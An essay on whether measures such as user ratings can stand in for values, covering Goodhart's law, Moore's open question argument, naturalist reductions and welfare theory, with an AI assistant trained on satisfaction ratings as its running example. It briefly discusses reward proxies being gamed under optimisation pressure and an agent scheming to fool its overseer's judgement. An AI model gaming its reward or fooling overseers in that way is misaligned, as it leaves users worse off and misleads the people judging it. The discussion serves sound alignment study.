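# Can a measurable property stand in for a normative one? Proxies, reduction and Goodhart's law

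## What it means for a measure to stand in for a value

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but can't measure directly. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for education, and developers of AI systems use scores and rewards as proxies for what they want a system to do. Moral philosophers ask whether a value such as goodness or fairness could itself be a measurable property, while economists and statisticians ask what happens to a measure once people aim at it. The best-known answer to the second question is Goodhart's law.

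Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that people consult about ordinary matters, such as whether to accept a job offer, what to do about a rash, or how to write to a brother they haven't spoken to in years. The company wants the assistant to leave its users better off but can't observe whether it does, so one week after each conversation it asks the user to rate their satisfaction with the help from 1 to 5. It waits a week so that flattery has time to wear off and bad advice has time to go wrong. The company uses the average rating to choose between versions of the assistant. It also uses the rating as the reward in training, so training adjusts the assistant in whatever way raises the rating.

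The target here is what the company wants to bring about, which is that the user is better off. The rating is a measure, an observable quantity that someone can record and compare. It becomes a proxy only when the company starts to use it to guide choices, rewards or training. Using the rating this way involves more than one substitution, because being better off differs from the user's opinion of the advice a week later, and that opinion differs from the digit the user taps, if the user answers at all.

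The company in the example chose its users' interests as its target, but it could have chosen another. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, preferences, interests or values, and asks whether an agent should do what a person intends or what is good for them. If the company had wanted only high ratings, perhaps because ratings sell subscriptions, the ratings would have been its target rather than a stand-in for it.

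### Normative and natural properties

"Better off" is a normative term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* introduces the idea with someone who thinks they shouldn't drink another Dr Pepper because they have already had two. The claim that they shouldn't drink another guides action in a way that the count of drinks alone doesn't. The entry also counts evaluative claims as normative, such as claims about what is good, praiseworthy or beautiful. A normative property is one that bears on what people ought to do or value, such as being good, right, fair or in someone's interest. A natural property is one that people can describe and investigate without normative words, such as a cost, a brain state, the number of drinks, or a rating of 4.

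To reduce a normative property to a natural one is to claim that they are one property under two descriptions. The usual comparison is with water, which is H2O even though the two concepts differ and people had the first for thousands of years without the second. A normative property is irreducible if it isn't identical with any natural property, however complex.

Supervenience is a weaker relation, and most philosophers accept that it holds. It means that two cases can't differ normatively without differing in some natural respect. Suppose a teacher gives two word-for-word identical essays different grades and says that both grades are deserved. The teacher must point to some further difference, such as one essay being late or one student having copied the other, and can't just say that one essay is better. In the same way, if one user is better off for having consulted the assistant and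 another isn't, something natural must differ between them, perhaps what the assistant told them or what happened to their health or savings afterwards. That difference need not show up in the rating.

Whether a property is natural is a separate question from whether anyone can measure it. The number of fish in the North Sea is a natural property, but nobody has counted them. A property could also be irreducible and still leave reliable traces that people can record. So being better off might be a natural property that a one-week survey measures badly, or an irreducible one that the survey tracks quite well.

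### Moore in 1903, Goodhart in 1975

The philosophical side of the subject goes back to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), which has a motto from Bishop Butler on its title page: "Everything is what it is, and not another thing". Moore held that goodness is simple, that nobody can analyse it in non-moral terms, and that it is distinct from every property that science studies. He accused those who disagreed of a "naturalistic fallacy", and he found it in hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*. His best-known argument, the open question argument, starts from the fact that someone can accept that a thing has some natural property and still sensibly wonder whether it is good. In the same way, someone can accept that a user gave the assistant a 5 and still wonder whether she is better off.

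Goodhart's law began in central banking. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleague Andrew Crockett studied whether the quantity of money predicted changes in output and prices. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that the first results suggested quite a stable relationship. Central banks were by then starting to set targets for the growth of the money supply to help control inflation. A central-banking blog reposted a first-person account of what followed, apparently Goodhart's own, as *Goodhart's law* (2018). It says that each country tended to choose the definition of money that had so far shown the steadiest link with national income, but that by 1975 many of these links had broken down, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions the banks had chosen.

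At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. The account describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, but it offers two mechanisms for the collapse. People whose behaviour the authorities want to control have a reason to adjust to the new rule, and authorities who have announced a target have a reason to appear to have met it.

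The line hardened as it travelled. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took it up in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities, and wrote the version that most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes a poorer way to tell students apart the more everyone expects to get one. ("Target" in these sentences means the number that people aim at. In the sense used for the assistant, the target is the value behind the number.)

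The popular wording of Goodhart's law drops his "tend to", which matters because many measures survive some use as a goal. The law is safer as an observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the target once people use it as the goal. How far and when this happens needs investigation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat the law as a name for several distinct failures. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, point to formal work that separates cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it does harm. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a predictor that learns from clean data and is then used on people who can alter their own data, at a cost, to change its predictions.

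Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them, often state Goodhart's law in terms of optimisation pressure, as *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* does. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high values of the proxy. If a traveller judges restaurants by how full they are, the fuller of two on the same street is probably a decent choice. But if the traveller searches a whole city for the fullest restaurant, the one they find may well be full because it is next to the stadium or gives away beer. The measure is the same in both cases, but the traveller is selecting from more options. Choosing between two finished versions of the assistant by average rating applies mild pressure, while training it over millions of conversations to raise that rating applies much more.

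The popular wording of Goodhart's law obscures a difference between Goodhart's case and the assistant's. Central banks had figures for inflation and national income as well as for money, so they could see when the link between them broke. The company has figures only for its ratings, so if they climb while its users do no better, it may not be able to tell from the ratings.

### Wiener's warning

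*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) had already brought the two questions together fifteen years before the Sydney conference. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. His example was programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. He took this as evidence against the comforting view that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it.

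Wiener worried partly about speed. A machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so that their criticism comes too late. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsalable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A worse case is a machine that learns strategy from war games and then controls real weapons. If the rules for winning the game don't match what a country actually wants, the machine could win on points even though the country is destroyed. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they can't stop in time had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

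Wiener's sentence contains both problems. Whether a stated purpose is the real one or an imitation is close to Moore's question, though Wiener wrote about what people desire, which may not be good for them. Goodhart's problem is close to the question of what a fast and capable machine does with an imitation. The warning is also conditional. The owner of the bottle factory could accept a crude measure of success if he walked through the warehouse every week.

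The philosopher Travis LaCroix treats the problem as one of delegation, using the economists' model of a principal who hands a task to an agent, such as a client who hires a lawyer. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that delegation can go wrong over objectives, when a proxy fails to capture what the principal wanted; over information, when the principal can't see what the agent is doing; and over whose interests count. One of his cases is predictive policing, where developers train systems on past arrests, so a biased record of where police made arrests stands in for what the system is supposed to predict. The rating in the running example is a problem of objectives in LaCroix's sense. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's earlier book,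 doubts parts of the wider framework but fully accepts the account of proxies, and suggests keeping the name "value alignment problem" for that part alone.

### Four claims that look alike

Write M for a measure and N for the normative property it replaces. Someone who says that M stands in for N could mean any of these:

- M is N.
- M, or some more complicated condition that people can describe in natural terms, always accompanies N.
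- M is a good-making feature, a natural feature in virtue of which something is N.
- M is an indicator of N, which means that it is evidence of N without being N or making anything N.

As an identity, the claim would be that being better off after a conversation just is being satisfied with it a week later. No survey could establish this, because even a perfect correlation leaves the question of identity open. If every animal with a heart also had kidneys, having a heart would still be a different property from having kidneys. Support has to come from a theory of what it is for someone's life to go better, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim. Suppose the assistant tells the user with the rash that it's nothing, and she feels relieved and gives a 5. The rash is in fact the first sign of an illness that a doctor would have caught that week. If she is worse off, the rating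 and the value are different things. An identity is attractive because, if it held, Goodhart's law would not apply, since the measure would be the value and could not diverge from it under pressure.

If M always accompanies N, they are like having a heart and having kidneys, two different properties that occur together without exception. The woman with the rash is an exception for the rating alone, but the company could add conditions. Perhaps users are better off whenever they are satisfied, have no untreated illness, have lost no money, and don't owe their satisfaction to a false belief. To support this version, the company would have to state the full condition without normative words like "harmful" or "proper", then show that it holds in new and unusual cases. The claim fails if there are always further exceptions, however many conditions the company adds. Some philosophers expect this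 of normative terms, a view known as shapelessness. Supervenience doesn't help the company here, because it guarantees some natural difference between users who fare well and users who don't, but leaves open whether anyone could state the pattern.

The good-making claim is easier to believe. A contented week may be part of what makes a life go well, and if it is, an assistant that makes its users more contented does them some good directly. Showing this takes an ethical argument, not rating data. The argument might compare two weeks that are alike in everything but contentment and explain why the contented one is better. The good-making feature would be the satisfaction, not the rating, since a user who taps 5 to dismiss the message has gained nothing. Even if the claim is true, the substitution can turn out badly, because contentment is at most one good-making feature among many. For example,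 the man who wanted to write to his brother may be content with an assistant that talked him out of it.

An indicator has to meet a lower standard. People rely on thermometers even though a reading isn't the warmth of a room and does nothing to warm it. The support for calling a measure an indicator is mostly statistical. The company could follow a sample of users with slower and more expensive methods, such as long interviews and another check after a year, and see whether high ratings go with good outcomes. Interviews are measures too, which raises a separate difficulty. Too much noise, bias because only pleased users answer, or a change in the conditions that made the indicator work would undermine the claim, but single exceptions would not. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives a good example of changed conditions. Sales of wedding rings may predict births a year or so later,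 and the correlation needn't be spurious. But a government that restricted the sale of rings to slow population growth would find that couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. A company that trains an assistant to get high ratings similarly risks breaking the link between ratings and good outcomes.

People seldom say which of the four claims they mean, and they can easily use evidence for one to support another. A trial in which ratings correlate with how users fared supports the indicator claim. If the company then trains for the highest rating it can get, it acts as though the rating were the value itself, or accompanied it in every case the training could reach. People can also reject a measure too soon. An argument that the rating isn't identical with being better off doesn't make the rating any weaker as evidence that users are better off.

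Anyone judging the rating can take the questions roughly in order of how much an answer would settle. The first is whether the rating and being better off are the same thing, because a yes would end the inquiry. The second is whether some describable pattern always accompanies being better off, since the company could build that pattern into a reward even if it weren't the value itself. If neither holds, the rating is at best evidence of the target or a part of what makes it up, and the company needs to know how good the evidence is when nobody can observe the target to check. The next questions are how noise in the measure affects what gets selected when the company selects for high ratings, and what happens to the good-making features that the rating leaves out. Arguments and models can answer these only partly, so the next step is to look for the gap between score and purpose in trained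 AI systems. The last step is to decide what to do with a measure that passes some of these tests and fails others.

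## First test: is the measure the same thing as the value?

The woman with the rash is a counterexample to the claim that being better off is the same thing as giving the assistant a high rating. But her case rules out only that measure, and the company can propose a more careful one, such as satisfaction not based on false beliefs. Moore thought he had an argument that ruled out every such measure at once.

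### Moore's open question

Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, sets out Moore's argument as two premises:

- Moral terms have no definitions in natural words that are true just because of what the words mean.
- If moral terms have no such definitions, then moral properties aren't identical with any natural properties.

It follows that no moral property is a natural property.

Moore supported the claim about definitions with a test of what competent speakers can doubt. Someone who asks whether a bachelor is an unmarried man has not understood the words, but someone who asks whether pleasure is good may have understood them perfectly. *Reductionism in Ethics* (Heathwood, 2013) sharpens the contrast by applying the test to the theory that "good" means "something we desire". A reasonable person can know that we desire a thing and still wonder whether it is good, but not whether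 we desire it. If the theory were right, these would be the same question, so the theory is wrong about what "good" means.

A philosopher who believes that "good" means "something we desire" will deny that the question is open, so Moore seems to assume what he set out to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* (2003) describes a way to avoid this problem. Moore's defender claims only that such questions *seem* open to competent speakers, which the opponent can grant, and then argues that the best explanation is that they are open. But there are other decent explanations, which weakens the argument.

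One objection to Moore's test is that correct definitions can be hard to recognise. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, but gave this up when they found cases of justified true belief without knowledge. As Heathwood points out, nobody refuted the definition simply by noticing that a person could wonder whether a justified true belief was knowledge, though that would have been enough by Moore's test. People also follow rules of grammar that they don't recognise when a linguist states them. Moore's defenders can reply that people who agree on all the other facts still disagree much more about morals than about grammar.

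A more radical rival, non-cognitivism, is that calling something good expresses approval rather than describing it. The question then seems open because a person can admit that something is pleasant without having decided to approve of it. This explains what Moore noticed without assuming his special property of goodness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, non-cognitivists got at least as much use out of his argument as his own side did.

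Even so, many philosophers think Moore had noticed something real. *Open question argument* (McPherson 2015) reports that the most influential modern defences of Moore's argument connect it with the role of ethical concepts in deliberation about what to do. R. M. Hare's version, which Heathwood reports, is the easiest to apply to a measure. If "good" meant "something we desire", calling a desired thing good would only repeat that we desire it, and nobody could commend anything by calling it good. An engineer who reports that the new version of the assistant is better for users is recommending it. If "better for users" meant only "rated higher", she would just be reporting a rating, and her colleagues could still ask why they should ship the new version.

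### Water and H2O

The main reply to Moore is that although moral terms have no natural definitions, goodness could still be a natural property. Chemists discovered by investigation that water is H2O, which nobody could have learned from the word "water". If goodness is related to some natural property in the same way, a competent speaker could wonder whether the two are the same even though they are.

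This reply depends on an account of how a word can refer to a property that its users couldn't describe. Hilary Putnam supplied part of it with a thought experiment about a Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but is a different compound, XYZ. People there also call it "water". Putnam claimed that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, and that this was so even in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the difference. Richard Boyd extended the idea to moral terms. On his theory, a word refers, roughly, to whatever property causally regulates its use, so that what people say with the word tends over time to become approximately true of that property. "Good" would then refer to whatever natural property, or cluster of them, regulates our use of "good" in this way.

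So Moore's argument, as he gave it, works at most against reductions that claim to follow from the meanings of words, not against those that claim to be discoveries. But a reduction of the second kind has to identify the property people have been talking about when they say "better off", not just one that correlates with their use of the term.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons tried to revive the open question against Boyd with a thought experiment of their own, which Freiman goes through step by step:

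1. Suppose that on Earth, certain natural properties regulate our use of "good" and "right", and that a theory about the consequences of actions captures them.
2. Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth. People there use "good" and "right" to judge actions and to reason about well-being, and they are usually moved to do what they call right.
3. They feel guilt more strongly than we do and sympathy less strongly. As a result, a different set of properties regulates their moral words, and a theory of duties captures those.
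4. On Boyd's theory, their word "good" and ours therefore refer to different properties and differ in meaning.
5. But if the two peoples met and argued about whether it is right to break a promise in order to help more people, they would seem to be disagreeing with each other. So the words don't differ in meaning, and Boyd's theory is false.

The comparison with water explains why the case has convinced people. A visitor to Putnam's Twin Earth who learns that the local "water" is XYZ will stop insisting that it is H2O, because she sees that the locals were talking about something else. But if she visits Moral Twin Earth and learns what regulates the local use of "right", she will still think the locals are wrong and object to what they do.

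Horgan and Timmons believe they can run the same argument against any naturalist theory. If the theory leaves open whether "good" refers to consequences or duties, the word's reference is indeterminate. If the theory assigns it one of these, they can describe a planet where the same theory assigns it the other. The naturalist must then concede either that the two peoples mean different things by "good" or that the same judgement is true for one people and false for the other.

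How much this proves depends on an intuition about an imaginary argument between people on two planets. Someone who thinks they would be talking past each other can keep Boyd's theory. Heathwood mentions a more concrete difficulty with the comparison. Chemists could start with a glass of water and investigate what it was made of, but it isn't clear what would play the role of that sample in the moral case.

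Freiman's own answer starts with how "good" works as an adjective, which Peter Geach had compared to "big". A big ant and a big elephant share no size, since each is big for the kind of thing it is. Freiman adds the example of "genuine". Whether being genuine is the same as having been painted by Vermeer is an open question, and the answer is no, because a gold coin can be genuine too. No single intrinsic property makes all genuine things genuine, but natural facts about a coin can settle whether it is a genuine gold coin. Freiman argues that facts about human beings could similarly determine what makes a good human being, and that these facts would be the same on both planets. He claims only that this view avoids the Moral Twin Earth objection, and allows that it may fail for other reasons.

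The idea is useful for the assistant even if the reader isn't persuaded by Freiman's ethics. The company only needs to know what makes things go better for a person, which is a narrower question than what good soups, good deeds and good weeks all have in common. Moore's test can still be applied to answers to the narrower question.

### Are the facts too different?

Derek Parfit, one of the best-known recent defenders of irreducible normative truths, objected that normative and natural facts are too different in kind to be identical. Chappell, in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, explains the point with an act that would kill many people and save no one. It is an important natural fact that the act would do this. But it is a further fact that this counts decisively against the act, and it doesn't seem that anyone could find that further fact by describing the act in more detail.

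The naturalist can answer that the difference lies in the words. Heathwood calls a fact nonmoral if people can express it in nonmoral terms, even if they can also express it in moral terms. So one fact can be both moral and nonmoral. On this view, Parfit mistook two ways of thinking about an act for two facts. Identifying moral facts with natural facts also explains supervenience, the principle that moral facts can't vary while all the natural facts stay the same. Frank Jackson has built an argument for reduction on this principle. Someone who thinks the properties are distinct has to accept necessary connections between them and may be unable to explain those connections.

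I don't think either side has a conclusive argument. Parfit's objection rests on how different natural and normative facts seem, but H2O doesn't seem much like water either until someone explains how a collection of molecules comes to flow, freeze and dissolve salt. Chemists have explained that, and naturalists need to explain in a similar way how a natural fact comes to count for or against doing something. The feeling that the facts are too different is partly a feeling that nobody has done this yet.

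### What a definition can't settle

Whoever is right about properties, defining a measure as a value doesn't make it one. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that some welfare economists say they use "welfare" only as a technical term for a person's preference ranking. They are free to do so, but if they then tell a minister that a policy is good for people because it raises welfare, they need the further premise that what ranks higher in people's preferences is better for them. Similarly, if the company labelled the average rating on a dashboard "user benefit", the label would be correct by definition, but the board could still ask whether users were benefiting.

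The missing premise may well be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that a follower of Moore can accept that every pleasant thing is good, and even that this is necessarily true. She denies only that the reason is that goodness and pleasantness are the same property. The open question therefore does not refute the weaker claim that some natural condition always accompanies the value.

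The one-week rating is not the same thing as the value, and showing this doesn't require Moore's argument. The rating is a digit that someone taps on a screen, and a user's toddler could tap it without making the user any better or worse off. The serious candidates for being identical to the value are things the digit might record. Among economists, the most widely defended candidate is people getting what they wanted.

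### Is a person's good the satisfaction of their preferences?

Fumagalli sorts theories of welfare into three families. On mental state theories, people are well off to the extent that they have experiences such as pleasure. On objective list theories, people need goods such as health, education and friendship to be well off, whatever they want or feel. On preference satisfaction theories, people are well off to the extent that what they prefer comes about.

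Satisfying a preference is different from making someone feel satisfied. A preference is satisfied when the preferred thing happens, even if the person never hears of it and feels nothing. If a user wants his brother to forgive him, and the brother does so without writing back, the user has what he wanted but may still give the assistant a rating of 2. The survey measures the feeling, so even if the preference theory were true, the rating would measure something else.

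The simplest version of the theory equates welfare with the satisfaction of people's actual preferences. The user with the job offer wants the job and gets it, but whether that is good for him is still an open question. In some cases it plainly isn't, such as when the firm is about to collapse and he doesn't know it. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons why this version fails. False beliefs lead people to prefer what is worse for them, and people don't always prefer things for their own benefit. A user who asks the assistant how to give a kidney to a stranger may get what she wants and be worse off for it, which is part of what makes the gift admirable.

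A defender of actual preferences can handle some of these cases. The man with the job offer also wants a steady income, more than he wants this particular job, so getting the job frustrates a stronger preference. This reply doesn't work for the kidney donor, whose strongest preference may be the one that harms her most.

Most defenders turn to informed preferences, which people form with accurate information and careful judgement. Hausman and McPherson grant, as Fumagalli quotes them, that this removes most of the difficulties. If the man knew about the firm's accounts, he wouldn't want the job. But a person can still ask, "He would want this if he were well informed, but is it good for him?" The kidney donor might know everything about the operation and want it just as much. Some philosophers refine the theory again by asking what a well-informed version of a person would want for the person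 as she actually is. The donor's well-informed self might be generous too, and still want her to give the kidney.

Defining "informed" is also a problem. *Alignment to What?*, a forum essay written from the standpoint of natural law, objects to every attempt to idealise preferences, because someone has to say which conditions make a preference better. Choosing those conditions by what people prefer is circular, and choosing them by some other standard means that preferences weren't the foundation. Fumagalli reports a similar complaint from economists, that "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" are themselves normative notions. A theory that needs them hasn't yet described welfare in natural terms.

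Fumagalli thinks these objections count more against *ideal* preferences, the ones a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive powers, than against informed ones. He argues that information and consistency come in degrees, and that how much of them a preference needs may reasonably vary with the choice. This is a fair defence of informed preferences as a working theory of welfare, but it is less helpful to someone who wants an identity that could be written into a reward, because we can no longer tell from the theory in advance which preferences count.

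More plausible versions of the theory are also harder to measure. The company needs only a few lines of code to record what users choose. To find out what they would choose if they understood their situation, it would have to interview them at length. It couldn't use interviews to find out what they would choose with unlimited cognitive powers, because nobody has such powers.

### Preferences as evidence

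Hausman and McPherson conclude that welfare economics does not need a theory of what welfare is. It needs only evidence of what is good for people, and preferences are reliable evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Hausman (2012) keeps this position in *Preferences in Welfare Economics* and holds that satisfying a preference does not in itself make a person better off.

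The difference matters when a preference is faulty. If getting what the man actually wants is what makes him better off, then the job does him some good even though he is mistaken about the firm, and that good has to be weighed against the harm. If his wanting the job was only evidence that it would suit him, then learning of the firm's debts cancels that evidence, leaving no benefit to weigh against the harm. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) accepts that there is little reason to satisfy preferences where they aren't good evidence of what will benefit people.

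The evidential view has its own burden of proof. A critical note by Sarch, *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015), objects that more work is needed to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available. Hausman and McPherson's two conditions give an idea of what the work would look like. Users of the assistant are probably good judges of whether a letter to a brother sounds like them, and poor judges of rashes. The same 5 would then be decent evidence in one conversation and weak evidence in the other, which an average over all conversations hides. (How far anyone can infer preferences from behaviour is a further problem.)

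### What alignment researchers use

AI developers commonly train language models by showing people two answers, recording which one they prefer, and rewarding the model for producing answers like the preferred ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the thinking behind such methods in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They reject the view that an AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as it can, and the view that a system aligned with many people should do the same for their preferences added together. They argue that preferences aren't fundamental to what values are, how we learn about them, or what people ought to promote.

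Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to find out how widespread the habit is. They began with four highly cited papers on training models from human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept 94 that dealt with value alignment in more than a passing way. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of 13 questions about it. They found that:

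- 82% of the papers use preferences as the stand-in for values, against 9% that base values on principles.
- 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values.
- 90% treat values as measurable, which the questions defined as open to recording with negligible loss of precision.
- 87% use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.

The 82% probably overstates how common preferences are in alignment research as a whole, because one of the four starting papers is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and papers that cite it are more likely than most to use preferences. The readers' judgements are also less reliable than the percentages suggest. Smart and colleagues put agreement between readers at about 85% overall, but the 15 rows in their table average about 70%. Readers agreed 86% of the time on preferences versus principles, 75% on whether a paper defines value,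 and only 54% on whether it assumes one kind of value or many, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Even with those caveats, it is striking that most of these researchers treat values as something they can record accurately, and that most don't say what they are recording. But researchers can use preferences as a proxy for values without claiming that the two are identical. For example, Smart and colleagues quote the OpenAI researchers who trained an early instruction-following model. They wrote that they had aligned it to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values in any broader sense.

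### Reduction and measurement are separate problems

As with the uncounted fish in the North Sea, whether a value is a natural property and whether anyone can measure it are separate questions. Each of the four combinations has a plausible case:

| | People have a measure that tracks it well | People have no such measure |
|---|---|---|
| **The target is identical with a natural property** | If being wrong just is being generally disapproved of, a careful opinion poll tracks it. | If a good life just is an enjoyable one, nobody can record the enjoyment in a whole life. |
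| **The target isn't identical with any natural property** | If the badness of early death is irreducible, a count of child deaths still shows which of two measles outbreaks was worse. | If the wrongness of painlessly killing a happy chicken is irreducible, someone may know all about chicken psychology and still not know whether it is wrong. |

Suppose that hedonism is true, and being better off is the same thing as having more pleasure and less pain. If the company replaced its question about satisfaction with one about how much pleasure the user had that week, it would still be using a proxy, because it would be recording reports of pleasure rather than pleasure itself. People forget, they compare themselves with their neighbours, and some always tap 4. An assistant that ended each conversation by telling users how much happier they seemed might raise the reports without increasing their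 pleasure. Goodhart's law would not apply only if the recorded quantity itself were the value, and hardly any theory of value says that it is.

If goodness is instead irreducible, a company can still aim at something natural without aiming at the wrong thing. Chappell, who defends irreducible normative properties, explains why. Critics such as Jackson object that these properties would have no role, because the fact that an act will kill many and save no one is surely enough to count against it, without an extra property of wrongness. Chappell agrees that the natural facts do the justifying, but holds that the irreducible properties mark which natural features matter and in which way.

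Chappell separates two questions someone might be asking when they ask why it is wrong to cause pointless pain. One is which feature of the act makes it wrong, and the answer is the pain. The other is what wrongness is, and Chappell's answer is that it is wrongness and nothing else. A person can accept both answers. Chappell even thinks something is wrong with a person who cares about goodness in the abstract and about her friends only because they are instances of it. In his view, people should mostly care about natural things like happiness and love, and an interest in rightness as such makes sense mainly when they don't know what matters, as in the chicken example.

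So even if Moore is right about goodness, the company makes no mistake in aiming at users' health, savings and friendships, provided these are good-making features. Aiming at a rating would be a mistake because a rating isn't a good-making feature.

### If there are no irreducible normative facts

Some philosophers think there are no irreducible normative facts. Sharon Street gave an evolutionary argument for this in 2006, as a dilemma for people who believe in moral facts that are independent of our attitudes. If natural selection shaped our moral intuitions without regard to those facts, the intuitions could be true only by luck. If it favoured intuitions because they were true, we need a biological explanation of how their truth helped, and it is simpler to say that creatures who cared for their children left more descendants. Defenders of independent moral facts have replies, and the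 argument is much weaker against someone who identifies goodness with a natural property like pleasure, because it is easy to explain why animals came to value pleasure.

Another argument is about what "irreducible reason" means. Defenders often explain the term with an example that nobody disputes, such as the reason to avoid agony. But almost everyone already wants to avoid agony, so the example doesn't show what the concept adds. It also gives no guidance on disputed cases, which people might hope irreducible facts would settle.

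If the sceptic is right, the company still has a target, but a different one. A sceptic can take "better off" to mean something like what the user would endorse by her own standards if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. The woman with the rash would take back her 5 when the doctor told her what it was. The gap between the rating and the target is as wide as before, but the target is now a complicated psychological fact, and the difficulties about informed preferences apply to it. The company is also no longer assured of a single right answer when one user's considered standards conflict with another's, or with its own. It would then have to choose whose standards to use and defend the choice, because no independent fact would settle the matter.

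### True Names

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls a mathematical formulation of a thing its "True Name" if the formulation holds up under heavy optimisation pressure. He hopes for a True Name of human values, which might remove the need to train AI systems on labels that are only proxies for what people want. Moore's argument doesn't rule this out, because a True Name needn't be identical with the value it names. It would be enough for the formula to track the value in every case an optimiser could reach.

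Alex Turner quotes Wentworth's definition of a True Name in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, and is fairly confident that nothing in his brain computes one for his values. He thinks of a value as a large collection of influences on decisions, each operating in certain contexts. Someone who values candy might have thousands of them, such as a tendency to grab it when they see it or to plan a trip to the shop when they're hungry. If they lost one of these, they would still value candy. But a search for whatever activated the collection most strongly would probably find some bizarre input rather than a future with lots of candy.

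Turner concludes that designers should avoid needing a True Name. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about whether his mother *judges* that he is working hard. She would have to correctly judge every scheme he could think up to make sure that he works. The other cares about working hard, so he has no reason to look for schemes that would fool her or himself. In Turner's account, the second child's values guide his search for plans, but they are not what he is searching to maximise.

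Turner calls his account of how the second child's mind might work speculative, and he doesn't yet have a satisfactory design for an artificial agent that plans in this way. His doubt is also about values in a psychological sense, meaning the influences that move a person to act, which can differ from what is good for that person. The company rewards its assistant for a judgement that users make a week later. This puts it in the same position as the first child's mother, who would need either a formula that always matched hard work or a way to raise a child like the second.

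## Second test: does a describable pattern always accompany the value?

Even if the value isn't identical with anything natural, the company could reward the assistant for meeting a condition that holds exactly when a user is better off. Frank Jackson's argument from supervenience implies that such a condition exists for every moral word, but it leaves open whether anyone could write one down.

### Jackson's long "or"

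Jackson published the argument in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) and aimed it at people who think that moral properties are distinct from all natural ones. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, sets out a version for right acts, which goes roughly like this:

1. Take a right act and describe it completely in natural terms, including how it relates to everything else in the world. Call this description D1.
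2. Rightness supervenes on natural properties, so any act that fits D1 is right.
3. Write a description like this for every other possible right act, and call them D2, D3 and so on. The list may be infinite.
4. Join all the descriptions with "or". Every possible right act is D1 or D2 or D3 and so on, because its own description is on the list. No other act is, because it would then match a right act in every natural respect without being right, and supervenience rules that out.
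5. So "is right" and the long "or" apply to the same acts in every possible case. Philosophers call such expressions necessarily coextensive.
6. Necessarily coextensive expressions pick out one property.
7. The long "or" picks out a natural property, so rightness is that natural property.

Jackson himself writes of "descriptive" properties. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, point out that these seem to include supernatural ones, such as being commanded by God. The difference matters little here. Most of Jackson's opponents accept supervenience and largely agree with him up to step 5, but many of them reject step 6.

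### Are properties that always go together one property?

The example of animals with hearts and kidneys doesn't count against step 6, because an animal could have one without the other. Jackson's opponents need a pair of properties where nothing could have one without the other. One of their examples is that a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, yet having equal sides and having equal angles seem to be different properties. Jackson and Bart Streumer, who defends the argument and extends it to all normative properties, reply that this is a single property under two descriptions. They add that people can invent endlessly many expressions that apply to the same things, so if each picked out its own property, there would be absurdly many properties.

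According to Suikkanen, most opponents hold only that *some* necessarily coextensive expressions pick out different properties, and they need not claim that all do. *Multiplying co-intensional properties* (Snodgrass 2024) also rejects Streumer's argument that properties would multiply without end.

Elliott Sober tried to go beyond competing intuitions by imagining two machines, one that reacts to closed figures with straight sides and one that reacts to anything with three angles. A triangle sets off both, but it seems to set off the first because of its sides and the second because of its angles. If the two properties have different effects, they are distinct. Suikkanen finds the example appealing but admits that it is controversial, and it hasn't convinced Jackson.

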